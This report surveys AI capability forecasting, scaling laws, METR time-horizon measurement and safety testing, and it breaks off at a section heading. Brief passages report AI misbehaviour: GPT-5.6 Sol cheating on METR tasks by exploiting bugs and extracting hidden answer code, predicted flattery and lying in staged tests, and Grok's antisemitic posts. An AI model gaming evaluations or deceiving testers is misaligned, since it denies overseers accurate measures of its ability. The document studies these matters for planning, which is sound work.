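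ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but it sets no required failure rate and lets the manufacturer choose the technology.

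The airline pilots' association ECA wants to keep the traditional standard of understanding. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that ECA considers systems unsuitable for such applications if nobody can understand or track their processing. ECA adds that calling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary. By that criterion, even a language model that only advised pilots would have difficulty qualifying. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference.

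## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability a year ahead been?

Guarantees about future models depend on capability forecasts. Since 2021, several groups have published numerical, dated forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with the results. The record is short and mostly concerns benchmark scores. AI progress has exceeded some forecasts and fallen short of others.

### The exercises and their results

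In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. By June 2022, the best MATH score was about four times what they had predicted.

A larger exercise began that same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

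The AI 2025 survey collected forecasts for only one year ahead. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later published an analysis of the results with the survey's organisers.

Two other groups grade their own forecasts. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes how AI might advance to superintelligence within a few years. Its writers graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its writers grade the following year.

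*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. Two of the panel's surveys asked about the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the first, from late 2025, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the second, from April and May 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

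| Exercise | Forecasters and design | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | Paid forecasters, about ten months ahead | MATH 13%; MMLU 57% | 50%; 67% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters, up to three years ahead | Average probability given to four AI results: experts 24.6%, superforecasters 9.7% | All four occurred |
| AI 2025 survey | 421 volunteers, one year ahead (medians) | RE-Bench 1.1; SWE-bench Verified 88%; Cybench 62%; OSWorld 60%; FrontierMath 40%; revenue $16bn | 1.13; 80.9%; 82%; 72.6%; 40.7%; $30.4bn |
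| AI 2027, predictions for 2025 | A small team, self-graded | Pace of progress 1.0; SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025; OpenAI revenue $18bn | About 0.65; 74.5%; about $20bn |
| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | Its writers, self-graded | 69 predictions, each for the next 12 months | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 339 experts on the panel (median) | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) 14% in 2026 | At least 33% |
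| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Same panel (median expert) | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The self-graded results depend on the method of averaging. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories of prediction and got a pace of 0.65, which means that an event the scenario placed ten months after publication would arrive after about fifteen months. Averaging over individual predictions gives 0.75, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule.

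Few of the State of AI Report's predictions are about capability. Others cover company takeovers, chip makers and government policy, and those about investment and geopolitics were the least accurate. Many of the misses were errors of timing. The 2023 report, for example, predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

### Errors in both directions

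In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was 40.7%, so the median was accurate, but errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30 points too low among people who had answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The 22 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reached a similar 42.4%, but they could revise their answers during the year.

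On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The organisers had also told everyone that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

Forecasts were instead too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Survey respondents overestimated the score by about seven points, and AI 2027 overestimated the mid-2025 score by more than ten. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, since earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It reported flawed test cases in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the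 benchmark. The forecasters may have judged the models' ability about right but assumed the benchmark had fewer flaws.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, roughly half the actual figure. Here too the starting point was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even starting from the correct $6.4 billion and assuming threefold growth, the top of the common range, would have given only $19.2 billion. The same respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

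Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on whom the organisers ask. Half of the AI 2025 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not representative even of AI researchers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025. Yet within the AI 2025 survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later.

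The tournament's participants overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not cautious about all technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

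### The jumps of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The foundation measured that last score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what information stays in the model's context. The change of harness accounts for the 37-point difference. With the standard harness, the best score still rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

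FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder addition to FrontierMath, started in July 2025 with a best score of about 5% on 50 problems. Its maintainers later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 they issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September. If a similar share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and models had answered all of them correctly but been marked wrong, the corrections would still explain less than half of the roughly 90-point rise.

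Most of the exercises in the table closed before ARC-AGI-3 existed, so their forecasters could not predict results on it. For FrontierMath, the clearest advance forecast is by Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a capability index combining 37 benchmarks would reach 169 by the end of the year, which she estimated would mean about 80% on FrontierMath's original three tiers. She gave no number of her own for Tier 4 and deferred to whatever the index implied. In April, traders in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave an 86% chance that the best score on the original tiers would reach 80% during the year.

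The year-ahead forecasts were reasonable, if slightly low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the FrontierMath score at 94% by September. Todd joined an expert panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. Models passed that figure before the end of 2025. He says his prediction was too low partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a figure between two trends. He also had not realised that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

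The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, failed even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, about three more than the forecast for 2026.

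The biggest surprise may have been in mathematical research. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Karger and colleagues' median expert was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated the solution, and doing so could take years.

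A successor to the AI 2025 survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). Its forecasts run to the end of the year, but some forecasters have already graded themselves. Cotra reviewed ten tasks from her January post in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on 13 August. She had given AI roughly an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by December and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

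AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, and a fourth seemed on track. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, producing publishable mathematics, and no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests. The forecaster's probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so they may prove accurate. Even so, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

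### Calibration and a worked score

Careful forecasters give a range or a full set of probabilities rather than only a median, so others can check whether their confidence was justified. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows little can still be calibrated by giving wide ranges.

Some AI 2025 respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI reports that 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 57.7% for revenue. The pooled figure for all seven questions with ranges is about 77%, close to the intended 80%. However, those 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, and one surprising outcome, such as the revenue figure, can make many forecasters miss at once. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence of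 how the same forecasters would do on seven other questions.

To score a whole distribution, one can ask how much probability the forecaster put below each of several thresholds, then compare this with what happened. In February 2025, the prices in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a small prediction market, implied these probabilities for the best score:

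| Range | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% |
| 35–40% | 9% |
| 40–45% | 12% |
| 45–50% | 15% |
| 50–65% | 21% |
| 65–100% | 37% |

(The market listed 38% for the top range, but its rounded figures added up to 101%.) The ranked probability score is

RPS = [ (F₁ − O₁)² + … + (F₅ − O₅)² ] / 5

For each of the five inner thresholds, F is the forecast probability that the result would be below the threshold, and O is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. The actual result was 40.7%.

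| Threshold | F | O | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0036 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 45% | 0.27 | 1 | 0.5329 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1 | 0.3364 |
| 65% | 0.63 | 1 | 0.1369 |

The errors add up to 1.0323, so the score is about 0.21, where zero is perfect. The traders did worse than a forecast that gave each of the six ranges an equal chance, which would have scored 0.11. Most of their error comes from the thresholds at 45% and above, because they had put more than half of their probability on scores over 50%. One bad score does not show that the market was badly calibrated, since a good forecaster will sometimes put most of the probability on the wrong ranges.

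### Why safety decisions depend on the upper tail

The ranked probability score treats forecasts that are too high and too low the same way, but a safety planner can't. If a developer prepares for a more capable model than the one that arrives, it wastes money and may delay a product, but if it prepares for a less capable one, its safeguards may fail.

Suppose that each unit of shortfall costs 19 times as much as each unit of unnecessary preparation. Preparing for a slightly higher level of capability wastes 1 unit if the model turns out weaker and saves 19 if it turns out stronger. It is therefore worth continuing as long as

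19 × P(stronger) > 1 × P(weaker)

The two sides are equal when the chance of a stronger model is 1 in 20, so the developer should prepare for the 95th percentile of the forecast. Because the median does not enter the calculation, two forecasters can agree on it and still recommend very different safeguards.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. METR, the organisation that measures these horizons, then put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, more than twice her 80th percentile from several weeks earlier. Nobody can yet say which forecast was better, because METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons. Its 95% confidence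 interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Checking the tail of a distribution takes many resolved forecasts. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. If they exceed it 15% of the time instead, there is still a 0.85⁷, or about 32%, chance that none will do so on seven independent questions, the number in the AI 2025 survey.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts for calibration. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios for planners to prepare for, as defence ministries do for contingencies whose probability they cannot agree on. This avoids relying on untested forecast percentiles, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to justify paying for preparations.

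Disagreement among experts is another reason to look beyond the median. Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. The median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Those higher forecasts look closest to being right so far, and anyone planning from the panel's median would have ignored them.

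### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities and behaviour

The AI 2025 survey also asked about risk ratings under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and 65% that the rating for autonomous action would do the same. Both increases happened. Respondents gave only 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Epoch AI also scored as having happened.

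A single event cannot show that 30% was the wrong probability, but the respondents' written explanations are more informative. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents concentrated on the expert and argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent new threats. They underestimated how much models would help beginners. A company that had planned for the most likely outcome in that forecast would have planned for no change.

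Even the scoring was uncertain, because OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. The categories had changed, so the next month AI Digest expected that the question about these weapons could not be resolved. It resolved as a yes only because the scorers later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. OpenAI had dropped the persuasion category, so the question about that never resolved. The outcome of a forecast of dangerous capability can therefore depend both on what a company chooses to measure and on what its models can do.

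Benchmark forecasts are most informative about danger when the test resembles the harmful activity. Cybench does, and the survey's median forecast fell further below the result on it than on any other benchmark. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, but Epoch AI notes that they are much tidier than real research, with clear feedback and little need for coordination. In a randomised trial cited by the AI Futures Project, experienced programmers worked more slowly when METR allowed them to use early-2025 AI tools, even though models were then improving rapidly on programming benchmarks. So a forecaster can predict a score correctly and still overestimate or underestimate its practical effect.

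In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. A planner therefore cannot settle how dangerous AI will be by adopting the views of the most accurate short-term forecasters.

None of the AI 2025 questions concerned models' dispositions, but AI 2027 did include predictions about them. It predicted that models in late 2025 would flatter researchers and lie in some staged tests, but that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample. The prediction had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some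 but not all of Grok's messages. Because the scenario gave no rate for such incidents, the dispute is about how to classify this one episode.

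## Why is the next model's capability hard to extrapolate?

Before training a model, developers can often forecast quite precisely how well it will predict text. The forecasters in the exercises above had a harder job because they had to predict which problems a model would solve. A model can get steadily better at predicting text while its success on a particular task stays flat for years and then rises within months.

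### What scaling laws predict

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the average penalty it receives for giving too little probability to the word that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and a scaling law describes the curve:

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that developers estimate from small training runs. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nothing can predict text perfectly. If b = 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above c. The formula holds only while developers use roughly the same training method and the same kind of data.

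OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known prediction of this kind. The company fitted the formula to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Soon after the main run began, it correctly predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. It also predicted part of the result on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group closely matched the result. OpenAI describes its predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

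According to the same report, some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### From predicting words to finishing tasks

A model's loss is its average error in predicting the words in a large body of text, and predicting most of those words depends on grammar and common knowledge. A model might learn to find security flaws in software while its loss barely changed, because so few words depend on that skill.

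The relationship is even less direct for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent chance p of success, and a mistake at any step ruins it. The chance of finishing the task is then p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% still leaves the model failing most 20-step tasks, but raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the completion rate from 12% to 82%. A forecaster who predicts 97% per step when the true figure is 99% would therefore expect the model to complete 54% of the tasks instead of 82%. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula leaves out, so they may complete real 20-step tasks more often than the table suggests.

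In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when the score jumped. Researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real.

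Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the choice of score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored arithmetic by how close an answer came to the correct digits, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. With a large enough test, they also found that small models sometimes succeeded. A model with a 1% success rate has a 61% chance of failing every question on a 50-question test, which would make the ability look absent.

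The table is consistent with both papers, since a smooth rise in the first column produces a jump in the second. For safety planning, the second column often matters more, because a cyberattack that gets 18 of its 20 steps right may do no damage. The work of Schaeffer and his colleagues is still useful to forecasters, who can find a quantity that improves smoothly and track that instead. They then need to know how that quantity translates into success at the task, ideally before any model can do the task.

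Later work suggests that this translation is unreliable for single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) accurately predicted a model's average score across many tests, but its predictions for individual tests were much noisier. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a problem with multiple-choice tests. A model gets the mark if it gives the right option more probability than every wrong one, so a forecaster must predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers as well as that of the right one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

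More flexible methods may do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to extend a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped law, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. However, the network was trained on results from openly available models, and it needs the early part of a curve. An error of two points can also matter a great deal if the test measures one step of a longer task, because it is the difference between 97% and 99% in the table.

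### Gains that arrive after pretraining

Scaling laws for pretraining describe the base model, but developers now add much of a model's problem-solving ability after pretraining. One method is reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It does not aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text, so a forecaster who watches only the pretraining loss will miss its effect. Developers can also give a model tools, such as a web browser, or scaffolding, which is software that runs the model repeatedly, divides up its work and returns the result of each action to it.

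Users can also give a model more inference compute, the computing power it uses while working on a task. The simplest way is to let it make several attempts. Suppose an agent has a 12% chance of finishing the 20-step task, makes ten independent attempts, and has a reliable test to identify a successful one. Its chance of success is then over 70%, with no change to the model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains by how much extra training compute would have improved performance by the same amount. If a model with a browser scores as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically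 cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months and a 20-fold increase about 26 months, so a cheap enhancement could bring forward a year or two of progress on some tasks. The estimates by Davidson and colleagues are old and come from a review of published results, not new experiments. Different enhancements also help with different tasks, so their gains don't simply multiply. But GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness, which shows that gains from the surrounding software can still be large.

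The amount of inference compute people use is also changing quickly. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 worth. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so this rise does not measure the models alone.

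### What different doubling times imply

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by extrapolating the results of finished systems, which already include the effects of training, tools and scaffolding. The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

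P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon, h, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Many accounts now give about four months, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The table applies this formula to a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

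| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours |
| About 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

These horizons range from about one 40-hour working week to more than five. After a second year, the horizon on the fastest trend would be 27 times as long as on the slowest. A company deciding how strong its safeguards must be in two years would reach very different answers depending on which rate it used, even though all three rates come from the same organisation's measurements.

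Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. An earlier start adds models to the fit, so a few unusual ones matter less, but it also gives weight to systems from before reasoning training, which don't reflect current methods. The horizon to extrapolate from is also uncertain. The top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than three doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

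Critics also question what the trend measures. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve almost guarantees that a new model will continue the exponential trend if it solves one more task than its predecessor. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has acknowledged several differences between its tasks and real work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth, since METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work.

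### When the tests run out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. The enlarged set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. The journalist Timothy Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could therefore tell whether the apparent acceleration early in the year was real or a statistical accident. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

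Near this ceiling, small decisions about the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day figure by only a few days. The treatment of cheating had a far greater effect in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

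METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
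|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, a gap of about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it cannot also be used as evidence for the trend.

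METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and others that call for judgement. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which implies tenfold growth in a year. The results were much weaker where no program could check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The trend on checkable work may therefore not carry over to choosing a research direction.

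### The August 2026 audit

Uncertainty about one measure would matter less if forecasters could compare several independent ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how far the public record provides them. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute and capability, but found he could not join the two datasets without strong assumptions.

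Only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had compute figures, but none had a METR horizon. Companies have become more secretive over time, so the missing figures are not random. A forecaster who treats them as random is in effect assuming that secretive companies turn compute into capability in the same way as open ones.

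Costa also found that METR had supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73.2%). METR's results share the same tasks and methods, so a mistake in either could affect them all.

Changing a test can also distort a trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task set. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a result that doubled on the old version would grow by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A seven-month doubling time would become about 5.8 months without any change in the models. This could explain part of the gap between METR's earlier and later figures, but it falls well short of explaining the 89 days. The sample is also very small, since Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference of this kind would take about 31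 systems.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the systems himself, so his percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. Developers presumably have much fuller private records. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible, but he wants each forecast to state which version of a test it uses, how it links that version to earlier ones, and how much of its evidence comes from the same source.

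### The case for a steady trend

The strongest evidence that progress is predictable comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and so can keep rising after models have mastered the easier tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for Astra, which came out in September. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of 169 by the end of the year therefore looks close to correct.

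This steadiness fits the finding that average scores are easier to predict than individual ones. At 14 points a year, the index rises only seven points in six months, which is roughly how long the jump on ARC-AGI-3 took. A safety planner usually needs to know about one ability, such as finding security flaws, and that ability may jump as ARC-AGI-3 scores did rather than rise steadily like the index. A model's relative strength can vary even between broad skills. Astra leads on the index overall, but Lee reports that it trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167.

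Forecasters can also convert the index into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Growth of 14 points a year then implies a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to the middle row of the doubling-time table. But Naam thinks such conversions greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. From company data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the converted figures are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure depends on an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the changing mix of tasks makes the growth rate hard to interpret. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, where the two models at the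 top of the index did not meet the standard for employees on real work tasks.

The trend may also have changed in ways outsiders cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's version of the index, which includes scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

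thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis in which two economists attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Outsiders can do little to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

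## How much can testing establish about a system's behaviour?

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of extrapolating from its predecessors. If many tests produce no failures, the developer can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails. The limit depends on the number of tests and on several assumptions, which hold better for a valve or a brake than for a frontier model.

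### What a clean run of tests rules out

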